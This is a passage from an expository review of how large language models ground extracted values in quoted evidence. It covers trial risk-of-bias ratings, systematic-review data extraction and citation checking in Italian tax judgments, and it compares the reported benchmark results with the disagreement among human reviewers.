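Selecting the relevant text is hard even in a short passage. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, built a system that answers questions about research papers using only text taken from them. They tested it on 100 query-passage pairs, 53 of which had no relevant text. The best large model, GLM-5, had an F1 of 48.7 per cent for selecting the right words. A small model that the researchers trained to mark each word as relevant or not reached 53.6 per cent.

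The small model's advantage was precision, at 65 per cent against GLM-5's 45. It returned nothing for 60 of the 100 passages, while one version of Mistral Small returned nothing for only 35. One query asked for the number of training examples left after downsampling (discarding part of the data). The passage described a dataset in detail but did not mention downsampling, yet four systems still selected text from it, including figures for the size of the dataset. In structured extraction, a model that did this would fill a field that should be empty with a number from the source and attach a genuine quote. The test was small, though, and Recski and colleagues did not measure how well annotators agreed on the right text.

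Another approach is to force the model to copy its quotes exactly from the source, as Menick and colleagues did with GopherCite in 2022. Exact quoting was much harder for models then. Without the restriction, their largest model copied perfectly about 75 per cent of the time after a short round of training. But the restriction did not ensure good quotes. When an untrained model had to quote this way on questions that called for an explanation, raters found only 21 per cent of its answers both plausible and supported. A version in which software picked the sentences most similar to the answer scored 42 per cent, though it also produced its answers differently. Training on human ratings and choosing the best of 16 attempts raised the figure to 67 per cent.

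Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested the same restriction on two small open models. They compared it with a plain prompt and with a repair step, in which software replaces an inexact quote with the most similar passage in the cited document. The scores measure how closely the quotes matched the reference passages on two sets of questions, one general and one biomedical.

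| Model and questions | Plain prompt | Restricted to source text | Repaired afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (8B), general | 12.8 | 55.1 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 3 (12B), general | 12.4 | 30.0 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B), biomedical | 6.2 | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Gemma 3 (12B), biomedical | 28.8 | 20.8 | 20.9 |

Both methods usually helped, but they lowered Gemma's score on the biomedical questions. The models also tended to cite the documents that came first. Each biomedical question came with five, and 82 per cent of citations went to the first two. For around 40 per cent of the general questions, every attempt to produce a valid citation failed, and the program returned a message that it could not answer.

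Repairing a quote can also hide an error. Suppose a guideline says to start a drug at 12 weeks, and the model enters 16 and misquotes the sentence to match. If the sentence has 20 different words, the two versions share 19 of the 21 words that appear in either, a similarity of 0.90. The program accepts anything above 0.7, so it would restore the correct sentence and leave the wrong value beside it. A verbatim check would have rejected the misquotation and exposed the error. After a repair, software has to compare the value with the restored quote.

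With all of these methods, the model still selects both the value and the passage attached to it. Qwen-plus, for example, attached a real sentence about a response limit to the satellite's abort limit. Even a quote that fully supports a value can mislead if the model leaves out a related passage. Menick and colleagues give the example of citing one study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. Similarly, if a guideline recommends a drug in one section and rules it out for pregnant patients in another, a judge who sees only the first passage will find full support for giving the drug to everyone.

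## Risk-of-bias ratings, where the passage and the answer can disagree

Before pooling the results of several trials, reviewers assess each trial's risk of bias, which is how likely it is that flaws in the trial distorted its result. The standard tool, RoB 2, comes from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. RoB 2 has 22 set questions in five domains: how the trial assigned patients to treatments, departures from the planned treatment, missing results, measurement, and selective reporting.

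The reviewer looks for relevant passages in the trial report and answers each question "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". Flowcharts turn the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk for each domain. The overall rating is generally the worst domain rating. A trained reviewer needs at least half an hour per trial, according to *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025).

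Each risk-of-bias question works like a field with a few permitted values, but the model can't copy the value from the document. It can copy the number of patients who dropped out, for example, but it has to judge whether that number is too high, and checking that the quote appears verbatim in the document doesn't test that judgement.

### One passage, two answers

Question 3.1 of the tool is "Were data for this outcome available for all, or nearly all, participants randomised?" *RoBuster* (Dhrangadhariya, Hilfiker and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that assigned 71 people to one group and 67 to the other, and assessed 69 and 64 of them eight weeks later. Two experts chose the passage reporting these numbers as their evidence, but one answered "yes" and the other "no".

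Neither answer required misreading the passage. The trial had data for 133 of 138 people, or 96.4 per cent, and the question doesn't define "nearly all". Dhrangadhariya and colleagues later set the limit at 95 per cent, which makes the answer "yes", but a limit of 97 per cent would make it "no". The instructions have to state the limit, because the quote only gives the numbers.

A single limit doesn't suit every outcome either. In *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models guidance that accepts data from 95 or even 90 per cent of patients for outcomes measured on a scale. For yes-or-no outcomes, the guidance compares the number of missing patients with the number who had the event. Five missing patients matter little if 60 others relapsed, but a great deal if only three did.

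The passage and the answer can disagree even when the limit is fixed. In another RoBuster trial, 104 people entered, five withdrew and 99 continued. GPT-3.5 and an expert cited the same passage for question 3.1. The model answered "yes", but the expert answered "no", saying that more than 5 per cent of the data were missing. Five out of 104 is 4.8 per cent, so either the trial lost more data than the passage mentions or the expert's label is wrong.

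### Scoring the passage and the answer separately

RoBuster is a collection of 41 physiotherapy and rehabilitation trials in which experts answered risk-of-bias questions and marked the passages that supported their answers. Dhrangadhariya and colleagues used ten of these trials to test GPT-3.5 through ChatPDF, a service that answers questions about PDF files. They gave the model one question at a time and asked it to answer and extract the supporting sentences. They scored separately whether the model found the expert's passage and whether it gave the expert's answer. The table shows six of the 22 questions.

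| Question | Same passage | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Was the allocation random? | 90% | 70% |
| Did differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem? | 40% | 30% |
| Was the analysis appropriate? | 80% | 50% |
| Were data available for nearly everyone? | 30% | 40% |
| Did the assessors know who had which treatment? | 10% | 10% |
| Did the analysis follow a plan fixed in advance? (nine trials) | 22% | 78% |

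For the question about a plan, the model gave the expert's answer in seven of nine trials but found the expert's passage in only two, so in at least five trials it reached the right answer with different evidence. For the question about the analysis, it found the right passage but gave the wrong answer in at least three of ten trials.

Different evidence may still be good evidence, but in one trial it clearly was not. The model correctly answered that allocation was random but supported this with a passage that contained nothing about the method of randomisation. That entry would pass a verbatim check and count as correct in a test that scored only answers.

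The model scored low on differences between groups partly because the evidence is usually in a table of the patients' characteristics, and the model often relied on the running text instead. ChatPDF reads the words and numbers in tables, but Dhrangadhariya and colleagues suspect that it has trouble matching rows with columns. The prompts also caused errors on the questions about measurement. They didn't name the outcome that the experts were assessing, so the model often described a different one. The scores are a poor guide to current performance because they come from ten trials and an old model, GPT-3.5.

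Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports*, built separate tests for finding evidence and interpreting it. Their benchmark, RoBBR, draws on reviews that used Cochrane's older tool, RoB 1, in which reviewers write a short justification for each rating. They used GPT-4 to split each justification into separate points and match them to sentences in the trial report.

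In the retrieval test, a model may select only as many sentences as are needed to cover every point, usually one or two, and its score is the share of points covered. In the interpretation test, it picks the real justification from seven options. In the main test, it rates the risk of bias.

| Model | Points covered | Right justification | F1 for rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.5% | 47.2% | 42.1% |
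| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.2% | 59.9% | 41.9% |

GPT-4o was better at finding evidence and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better at interpreting it, although the two models look equal if one compares only their ratings. A designer could therefore give each stage to a different model.

The choice of sentences limits how accurately the model can rate trials. When GPT-4o rated trials from selected sentences alone, its F1 was 31.5 per cent with Claude's selection, 40.3 with its own and 46.1 with the reference sentences. The margins of error are 5 to 8 points either way, so only the difference between the lowest and highest scores is clear. Even with the reference sentences, which came from the reviewers' own justifications, the ratings were often wrong.

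### Choosing the evidence before the rating

One part of Huang and colleagues' LogiMed-RoB benchmark covers 1,048 ratings from 659 trials. The model reads a short passage of numbered sentences from a trial report, lists the sentences that bear on the question, and then gives a rating.

The researchers ran one model with and without the first step to see whether it helps. Accuracy was 64.2 per cent with the step and 63.7 per cent without, a difference of about six ratings. Like the satellite study, this comparison gives no sign that asking for evidence improves the answers, though a single run can't rule out a small effect. Showing the model only the experts' sentences lowered accuracy to 61.4 per cent, possibly because those sentences left out context.

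More context also helped in ROBoto2, a system that suggests answers and passages to human reviewers. Chintalapati and colleagues tested models on 245 pediatric trials that experts had assessed. F1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 0.60 with one retrieved paragraph to 0.67 with five and 0.71 with the whole paper. It was 0.66 with the passages the experts had marked, but that score isn't comparable with the others because they had marked passages for only 442 of the 4,403 questions.

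The other part of LogiMed-RoB tests whether a model's ratings follow from its own answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's domain ratings matched the flowcharts 87.6 per cent of the time, but only 45.1 per cent of its assessments were consistent at every step. Software can prevent such contradictions by applying the flowcharts to the model's answers, as ROBoto2 does.

It is less clear whether this makes the ratings more accurate. Huang and colleagues report that accuracy rose for all eight models they compared, from 34.9 to 58.4 per cent for Qwen3 (32B) and from 67.9 to 70.8 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But another of their tables lists 635 cases in which Gemini's direct rating was right and the derived one wrong, and only 170 of the reverse. The two tables show the same direction of effect only for Qwen3 and Llama 4 Maverick.

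### What counts as unsupported

Huang and colleagues call a correct rating a "blind guess" if the overlap between the model's evidence and the experts' is below 0.8. They calculate overlap by dividing the number of sentences that both chose by the number that either chose. Blind guesses made up 31.6 to 48.3 per cent of all ratings, depending on the model.

That is a very strict test. If the experts marked one sentence and the model chose that sentence and one more, the overlap is only 0.5. When the two selections contain fewer than five distinct sentences in total, only an exact match passes. When the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.1, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of blind guesses fell from 46.3 to 3.1 per cent, so most of the answers first counted as blind guesses drew partly on the experts' evidence.

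The sentences the experts chose aren't always the best evidence. For a rating about missing data, they chose a sentence about the decision to recruit 256 patients. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose two sentences about how the analysts filled in missing data and which patients they included. Its rating was correct and its evidence seems more relevant, but the benchmark counts the answer as a blind guess.

Models also gave wrong ratings after choosing the right evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 18.6 per cent of the cases where it had chosen the right evidence, and the weakest model in 40.1 per cent. In one case, Gemini and the experts both relied on a sentence saying that the study was open-label, meaning that people knew which treatment they were getting. Gemini rated the risk of bias high, while the experts rated it low. The experts may have done so because the trial measured cells and proteins in the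 blood, which patients' expectations are unlikely to change.

Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, looked for evidence after the model had answered. GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 assessed 97 trials from one Cochrane review and explained each answer. A search program then retrieved the five passages from the trial report whose words best matched the question, answer and explanation. GPT-5 judged whether these passages supported the answer, and quoted from them.

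The judge's verdict could be "supported", "contradicted", "not found" or "out of scope". Liang and colleagues define evidence support as the share of "supported" verdicts. Their conservative hallucination rate counts "contradicted" and "not found", and their strict rate adds "out of scope". GPT-5's answers had 64.3 per cent support, a conservative hallucination rate of 34.8 per cent and a strict rate of 35.7 per cent.

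The answers agreed with the human reviewers much more often than that. After the researchers merged the options into two categories, accuracy ranged from 78 to 98 per cent across the domains. In a pooled analysis, 89.5 per cent of GPT-5's answers were correct and 65.5 per cent had a supporting passage among the five, so at least 24 per cent were correct but had no such passage.

The trial reports may still have contained the evidence. Support rose steadily as the judge received one, three and then five passages, which suggests that some of the "hallucinations" were search failures. When Chintalapati and colleagues tried the same search method with the question alone, it put the human-chosen paragraph in the top five only 37 per cent of the time. The hallucination rate is therefore better read as an upper estimate, though GPT-5 was judging its own answers and its errors as a judge could push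 the rate either way.

### When there is nothing to quote

No passage can prove an answer of "no information", just as none can prove that a field should be empty. Under the guidance for the question about random allocation, reviewers should choose this answer if the report states only that the trial was randomised. A reviewer could quote that statement, but it supports "no information" only if no other passage describes the method. The same statement can justify "probably yes" if an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and the journal had a strict word limit.

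Retrieval makes this harder, because a model that sees three paragraphs can tell only what is missing from those three. In ROBoto2, the better of two search methods included the human-chosen paragraph in its top three 45.5 per cent of the time. When GPT-4o answered "no information", the experts had given the same answer only about 37 per cent of the time. This figure averages several set-ups, including some in which the model saw only one paragraph, so some of the wrong answers may have correctly described the text it saw. GPT-3.5 had the opposite problem and almost never chose "no information".

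In examples from LogiMed-RoB, Gemini 3.1 Pro filled the quote field with "No information provided in text", both when it found no information and when a question didn't apply. A verbatim check would flag these words as an invented quote and could delete a correct answer. It would be better to let the field stay empty in these cases and search separately for evidence against the answer, as VERGE does for negative findings.

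Scores can mislead here too. For two RoBuster questions about departures from the planned treatment, GPT-3.5 matched the expert on both passage and answer in nine of ten trials, but every match was a "no information" answer. None of Liang and colleagues' four verdicts clearly fits a correct "no information" answer, and if a judge returned "not found", the answer would be counted as a hallucination.

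### Reviewers who disagree

All these tests compare models with human answers, which are unreliable. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. Two reviewers who used ROBoto2 on the same 20 trials had a kappa of 0.40, even though both saw the model's suggestions, which may have made their answers more alike. One was more cautious than the other, and they settled every difference by discussion.

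Other studies found even less agreement. *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment* (Sahu, 2026) cites a kappa of 0.16 among experienced reviewers using RoB 2, and one of 0.02 between Cochrane's reviewers and outside reviewers in an earlier study. Claude 2's ratings had a kappa of 0.22 with Cochrane's. Sahu argues that we can't tell from such a result how much of the disagreement comes from the model's errors.

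A model can appear to be wrong when the reviewer it is scored against picked the worse answer. Suppose two reviewers choose between two equally common answers, and each independently picks the better one with probability *a*. They agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree 70 per cent of the time, which is a kappa of 0.4, *a* is about 0.82. Scored against either reviewer, a model that always picked the better answer would then appear to be wrong in about 18 per cent of cases.

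In Liang and colleagues' study, GPT-5 exactly matched 91 per cent of the overall ratings published in a Cochrane review. The review came out in 2023, so the model may have seen the ratings in training, which could explain the very high agreement.

Experts disagree about passages as well as answers. Dhrangadhariya and colleagues wrote detailed flowcharts to guide their two experts, but the average F1 between the passages they marked was still only 28 per cent, and zero for 11 of the 22 questions. In one trial, GPT-3.5 found the right passage where the expert had marked the wrong one, and the researchers corrected the label.

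One way to deal with this is to measure human agreement before testing any model. The AI Incident Tracker, which sorts reports of harm involving AI into risk categories, is an example from another field. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) introduced its classifier, and MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of it. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then agreed on a final label for each. Before they conferred, their kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act.

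Four of the eight models did worse than chance on the EU risk levels. MIT then added five clarifications to the prompt, after which Claude Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the human baseline on all five sets of categories. But MIT used the same ten incidents to improve the prompt and to test it. The baseline is also easy to reach, because agreed labels contain fewer errors than one reviewer's labels. In the calculation above, a model no better than either reviewer would match the more accurate answers 82 per cent of the time, while the reviewers match each other only 70 per cent of the time.

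MIT's report doesn't mention requiring the classifier to quote the incident reports. The models did give reasons for their ratings, and Claude Opus 4.6 used these to propose the clarifications. Quotes would have made it easier to tell whether a model had overlooked a fact in a report or had interpreted the EU's categories differently from the reviewers.

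## Trial data for systematic reviews, and what the human checker gains

Reviewers also copy each trial's design, patients, treatments and results into a table, and a meta-analysis then combines the results statistically. Normally two people extract the data independently, or one extracts and the other checks. Errors still get through, and Gartlehner (2024), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, cites a finding that up to 63 per cent of the studies in systematic reviews have at least one. In a test on ten trials, Claude 2 extracted 96.3 per cent of 160 items correctly, and comparing its output with the human-made record also exposed 21 minor errors in that record.

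A model could therefore replace the first person. Staged prompts might improve its draft, and quotes might help the second person check it.

### Prompts that tell the model to look again

*Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* (Oami, Okada and colleagues, 2026) tested three prompts on 36 sepsis studies. The first was a plain request, and the second, a chain-of-thought prompt, added "Let's think step by step" at the start. The third, a self-reflection prompt, had the model find problems in its answer and then improve it. This is similar to the self-verification of clinical notes, but without quotes. The models date from the first half of 2024, and each prompt was run in three sessions.

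Each session produced 504 background items, such as eligibility criteria, and 208 outcome items, such as deaths in each group. A background item counted as free of error if about 80 per cent of its information was correct, but the outcome numbers had to be right. The table gives the average for background items over the three sessions and the outcome errors from the first session only.

| Model | Prompt | Background items without error | Outcome errors (of 208 items) | Errors that were omissions |
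|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | Plain | 81.6% | 77 | 62 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Chain-of-thought | 82.2% | 80 | 63 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Self-reflection | 85.0% | 91 | 77 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Plain | 92.4% | 31 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Chain-of-thought | 91.0% | 38 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Self-reflection | 93.5% | 47 | 41 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Plain | 90.2% | 143 | 136 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Chain-of-thought | 89.2% | 136 | 126 |
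| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Self-reflection | 91.7% | 80 | 73 |

The prompts changed accuracy on background items by at most 3.4 points. On outcomes, self-reflection, in which the model reviews its answer, helped Gemini a great deal but seems to have hurt the other two models. Nearly all of their extra errors were omissions, and the number of fabricated values stayed at two for each model.

This fits the arithmetic for self-correction in clinical notes. With the plain prompt, Claude got 177 outcome items right and 31 wrong, so a review would help only if the share of errors it fixed were more than 5.7 times the share of correct items it made wrong. Gemini started with 65 right and 143 wrong, so a much less reliable review could help.

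The outcome counts need some caution because they come from one session. On background items, ChatGPT-4o made more errors with self-reflection than with the plain prompt in the first session (93 against 79), although self-reflection did better on average over three sessions. Repeating the same prompt gave the same outcome data only 45 to 66 per cent of the time, depending on the model. With the plain prompt, ChatGPT-4o got 64.4 per cent of outcome items right on average over all sessions, Claude 80.7 per cent and Gemini 27.8 per cent. Self-reflection raised Gemini's average to 63.0 per cent. Oami and colleagues also mention that Claude extracted outcomes better with the modified prompts in some scenarios, but the first-session counts show the opposite.

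Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, ran a larger comparison in April 2025 with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3. They used 58 trials from six meta-analyses. Their "four-step prompting pipeline" consists of four alternative methods, which they compared with one another:

- a general prompt, which also required a confidence level and the section of the paper that each value came from;
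- self-reflection, in which the model received its first answer and the paper again and revised the answer;
- a merger of the three models' answers, mostly by majority;
- a customised prompt that named the outcomes each meta-analysis needed.

Self-reflection raised recall by 1.8 points and precision by 0.1 on average. Merging raised recall by 5.9 points and precision by 2.0. The customised prompt raised recall by 14.8 points and lowered precision by 0.8.

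The self-reflection result does isolate the effect of one extra pass, because the model revised the output of the general prompt, and that effect was close to zero. Li and colleagues did not test a version that didn't require the model to name the source section, so we can't tell whether that requirement helped.

The customised prompt did so well partly because the gold record contained only the outcomes used in each meta-analysis. With the general prompt, the model had to guess which of a trial's many outcomes the reviewers wanted. Huang and colleagues raised the same problem about self-correction, where a clear first prompt could help more than asking the model to review its answer.

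Newer models make fewer errors, but no published comparison of plain and staged prompts for this task seems to include models from 2026. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, gave both models the same single prompt and eight studies of repeat knee surgery in young patients. GPT-5.2 got 328 of 384 fields fully right and Gemini 3 Pro got 326. The scoring was strict, so if a paper gave an average with both a standard deviation and a range, the record needed all three.

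They report that at least one model was right in 95.1 per cent of fields, but their own counts add up to 339 fields, or 88.3 per cent. In 28 fields both models gave incomplete answers, and comparing the two records would miss any detail that both left out. In *Automating data extraction in meta-research* (2026), which used psychology papers, Claude Opus 4.6 got 91.3 per cent of about 770 answers right and GPT-5.2 got 88.7 per cent.

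### Numbers with no sentence to quote

Most of the errors in these studies were omissions, so quotes would not have exposed them. Missing values made up 87.8 per cent of the errors that Li and colleagues counted.

Quotes can help a checker notice when the model has put a number in the wrong trial arm. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model gave the size of the control group as 32 when it was 17. If the paper says "32 patients received the drug and 17 received placebo", a checker who reads that sentence will see the mistake. But trial reports put many of their numbers in tables, and a quoted row such as "Patients 32 17" doesn't show which column is the control group. A quote from a table therefore has to include the row label, the column heading and the unit.

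The number can also be for the wrong patients. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes TrialMind, a system that searches for trials, selects them and extracts their data. In one of its examples, a paper reports how many people received a cell therapy and later gives results for those with one type of lung cancer. If the review covers only that cancer, the total for everyone is the wrong number to extract. The model may quote that total correctly, and the checker will catch the error only by noticing that the sentence is about a different group. TrialMind also confused "overall response" with "complete response", a narrower measure of how well a cancer treatment worked.

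Some values have to be calculated because the paper doesn't state them. If a trial assessed 256 people and randomised 180, then 76 were excluded before randomisation, but the number 76 may not appear in the paper. In *AI-driven evidence synthesis*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 2 got this item right in only 2 of 22 answers, although it got 94.8 per cent of all items right. Of its 98 errors, 79 concerned numbers of participants, and about 62 per cent of all errors were failures to infer a value implied in the paper. A strict quote-or-abstain rule would make these omissions more common.

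A better rule is to quote the numbers that go into a calculation and have software do the arithmetic. TrialMind does this for trial results. The model finds the relevant passage, extracts the numbers, and then writes a short Python program that converts them to the form the meta-analysis needs. For example, if a paper reports that 42 per cent of 50 patients responded, the program calculates that 21 patients did. A reviewer can check the passage, the numbers and the calculation separately.

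TrialMind got between 65 and 84 per cent of results right, depending on the type of cancer treatment, compared with 50 to 54 per cent for GPT-4. The comparison doesn't measure the benefit of the stages, because GPT-4 received only a one-sentence request for the result. Of TrialMind's 76 errors, 36 were inaccurate values and 27 were failures to extract a value that was there. In another ten, the data were missing from the text that TrialMind received, and only three were values with no basis in the paper.

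Correct arithmetic doesn't help if the model misunderstands a number. Many papers print an average with a second number in brackets, such as "5.2 (0.8)". The 0.8 may be a standard deviation (SD), which measures how much patients differ, or a standard error (SE), which measures the uncertainty of the average. They are related by

SD = SE × √*n*,

where *n* is the number of patients. With 100 patients, a standard error of 0.8 means a standard deviation of 8. A meta-analysis often weights each trial by *n*/SD², so entering 0.8 as the standard deviation would give this trial 100 times its proper weight. The quote "5.2 (0.8)" would pass a verbatim check and contain the extracted number. The words that settle its meaning are often in a footnote or in the methods section.

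Values read from a graph have no text to quote. The model can quote the caption, which shows what the graph measures, but the checker still has to read the graph to verify the number.

### What the checker sees

TrialMind links each extracted value to its source without having the model copy quotes. Software splits the paper into numbered chunks, and the model returns each value with the numbers of the chunks it came from. When the reviewer clicks on a value, the program displays those chunks. As with the line numbers in guidelines, the displayed text always comes from the source, but the model can cite the wrong chunk, and a chunk may contain many figures besides the right one.

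Wang and colleagues argue that reviewers can find and correct hallucinations by reading the linked text, but they did not test this separately. In their user study, two people each extracted data from five papers by hand and corrected TrialMind's output for another five. Only the second condition included a draft and links, so either could have produced the gain.

*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger pilot by the same team. It tested LEADS, a small open model that the team had trained on data from systematic reviews. Two medical researchers each completed 360 extraction tasks from 90 trial reports. For half of the tasks, chosen at random, they saw the values LEADS had extracted. The paper doesn't mention any quotes or links in the interface, but the researchers still found that the values helped them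 locate the relevant part of a report, perhaps because a person can search a PDF for a number.

The researchers using LEADS seem to have corrected many of the values it extracted. They reached 85 per cent accuracy overall, while in a separate test LEADS alone got 66.2 per cent of study characteristics and 56.7 per cent of trial results right. The two tests used different samples, so the comparison is only rough evidence.

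Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, ran a randomised crossover trial, in which each reviewer worked both with and without help from a model. Five Japanese reviewers completed 20 forms about English articles on mpox. For the assisted forms, they saw a Japanese summary that OpenAI's o3 had written from the article's first 10,000 characters, probably about half of an average paper. The summary had fields for time, place and people, and three to five bullet points, but the trial report mentions no quotes or links. Some of the time saved may have come from reading Japanese instead of English.

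*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, covering 9,341 items from 63 studies in six reviews then under way. It compared data extraction drafted by one person and checked by another with extraction drafted by one of three Claude models, from 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet, and checked by a person. Adjudicators settled the differences without knowing which method had produced which version.

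| Study | Help for the checker | Accuracy with help | Accuracy without | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, TrialMind | Values linked to passages | 23.5% higher | – | 63.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, LEADS | Extracted values | 85% | 80% | 30.6 seconds per task (83.3 against 113.9) |
| Ishikane and colleagues | Summary | 100% | 100% | 7.9 minutes per article |
| Gartlehner and colleagues | Model's draft | 91.0% | 89.0% | 41 minutes per study (median) |

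The time saved in the mpox trial could be due to chance, because its 95 per cent interval runs from a loss of 1.5 minutes to a gain of 17.3. The perfect accuracy is weak evidence too, because one specialist judged only whether each summary had the right meaning. TrialMind has the largest gains and the only interface described as having links, but a study of two people can't show that the links caused the gains.

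Gartlehner and colleagues provide much better evidence that a model's draft can replace a person's. Major errors were about equally common with the model (2.5 per cent of items) and without it (2.7 per cent). Missed items were the most common error in both versions, and quotes can't reveal them.

None of these studies varied whether quotes were present, and no published experiment seems to have given people the same model-made record with and without quotes. The nearest evidence comes from a trial that used no language model. *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, by Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, tested software that lets the person extracting the data flag the source of each value in the article, so that a second person can go straight to it. The trial randomised 26 pairs of people to different orders of working. Each pair extracted two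 articles with flags and two without, and in another two both members extracted the data independently.

An early analysis found error rates of 18 per cent with flags and 17 per cent without, and both methods took about 90 minutes per article. In the final analysis, from 2019, the error rates were 17 and 16 per cent, and work with flags took 20 minutes longer per article (95 per cent interval 1 to 40 minutes). Placing flags by hand takes time, and the recorded times covered both extraction and checking. A model can add links in almost no extra time, so the 20-minute difference may not apply when a model does the linking. But easier access to the source did not reduce errors, which is a reason to doubt that links from a model will do so on their own.

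One possible reason is that a link directs the checker's attention to one passage. A checker who finds the number there may stop reading, even if the passage concerns the wrong group or a later table corrects the number. The quote can then make a wrong value more convincing.

An invented example shows how this could cancel the benefit. Suppose a model's record has ten wrong values, and a checker who searches the paper finds seven, leaving three. Now suppose the model adds quotes, and six of the wrong values plainly conflict with theirs, so the checker finds all six. The other four have genuine quotes about the wrong arm or time point. If the checker still searches the paper for these four and finds them at the same 70 per cent rate, an average of 1.2 errors remain. If the checker trusts the quotes and finds only one, three errors remain, as many as without quotes. If the checker finds none,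 four remain, one more than without quotes. Checking would probably be faster in all three cases, so a study that measured only time would count each as an improvement.

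## Legal texts, split into steps and matched to the source

Court judgments suit automatic checking better than most documents because judges cite laws and earlier cases by number and year. A program can look for "no. 26689/2022" in a judgment even if the model abbreviated the court's name. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) built such a check into a pipeline that turned 328,605 Italian tax judgments into structured records.

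The pipeline makes a separate record for each legal issue the judge decides. In one case, a new snail farm bought a tractor and claimed back the VAT before it had sold anything. The record gives the issue (whether the VAT was deductible), the outcome (it was), the facts, the authorities cited, the reasons for citing the main ones, the judge's reasoning and a summary.

### One prompt or two

If the section with the judge's reasons is shorter than 4,100 characters, DeepSeek V3 fills in the whole record from a single prompt. Otherwise, the model first lists the issues in one call, with the question, outcome and summary for each. The program then makes one more call per issue, supplying that issue's question and outcome along with the full judgment. The model returns the facts, the authorities, the reasons for citing them and the judge's reasoning, which the program adds to the issue's record.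 Merging is simple because each field comes from only one call.

The program recognised the heading of the section it is supposed to measure in 39 of the 50 test judgments. When it finds no heading, the pipeline uses the single prompt, however long the judgment is.

Piccioli and colleagues split the task because the model's outputs seemed to tend toward a certain length. With one prompt, its outputs for long judgments were too short and left out issues. The team believes a stronger model would need only one prompt. But they give no figures comparing one step with two, and they don't score the two routes separately.

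Such a comparison would have to allow for random variation between runs. When Piccioli and colleagues ran the pipeline twice on the 50 test judgments with identical settings, it divided only 30 of them into the same issues both times. The runs found 78 and 83 issues, with 63 in common, so pooling them would give up to 98. Some of the extra issues would be false or would divide the judgment differently, but others might be issues that the first run missed. A second run would cost about a third of a US cent per judgment.

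The model's main error was missing issues. Two tax-law experts listed the issues in the test judgments, and the model found 70 per cent of one expert's issues and 82 per cent of the other's. Only 4 of the 78 issues it listed were absent from the judgments. The prompts, including the first one in the two-step route, contribute to the omissions by stating that there are generally one or two main issues. When each judgment counts equally, recall rises to 86 and 92 per cent, so the omissions are concentrated in a few judgments with many issues, the kind that splitting was meant to help.

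### Catching invented citations

After extraction, the program tries up to three ways of finding each cited law, case or administrative document in the judgment:

1. It searches for the text of the citation, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
2. Linkoln, a program that recognises Italian legal citations, converts the citation and all those in the judgment to standard identifiers, which the pipeline compares.
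3. It searches for the citation's number, and then for its year within 100 characters of that number.

The program keeps a citation if any of these checks succeeds. General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or year, and the model often listed other concepts, such as tax residence, as principles. The experts therefore listed 182 recognised principles, and the program keeps a principle only if it is on that list and its name appears in the judgment.

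The experts checked 264 citations by hand. They counted a principle as hallucinated if the judgment didn't mention it or if it wasn't a legal principle.

| Type of citation | Extracted | Hallucinated | Hallucinated and removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal principles | 29 | 20 | 20 |
| Laws, cases and administrative documents | 235 | 11 | 9 |
| All | 264 | 31 | 29 |

The filter reduced the hallucination rate from 11.7 to 0.9 per cent but also removed 7 of the 233 valid citations. It deleted about four invalid citations for every valid one, whereas the quote check on satellite test records deleted mostly correct values. The filter had more errors to find, and it could match a citation by number and year when the wording differed.

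The starting rate of 11.7 per cent includes 12 labelling errors, where the phrase appears in the judgment but doesn't name a legal principle. Only 19 of the 264 citations (7.2 per cent) were missing from the judgment.

Both hallucinations that got through were court case citations that named the wrong court. They passed the third search because their combination of number and year matched one somewhere in the judgment. These were two of only 11 hallucinated citations outside the principles, so a model that invented more cases could leave more of them in the final records.

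Another gap comes from grouping citations. The model is prompted to put cases that the judge cites together into one item, and the program deletes an item only if every citation in it fails. The program therefore keeps an invented case if the model puts it in the same item as a real one.

The filter also doesn't apply to the free text. According to the summary in the snail farm record, the judge referred to Article 30 of the VAT decree, but the list of authorities contains only Articles 4 and 5 of that decree. Either the list is missing an article or the summary includes one that the judge didn't use, and the pipeline has no check to detect the conflict.

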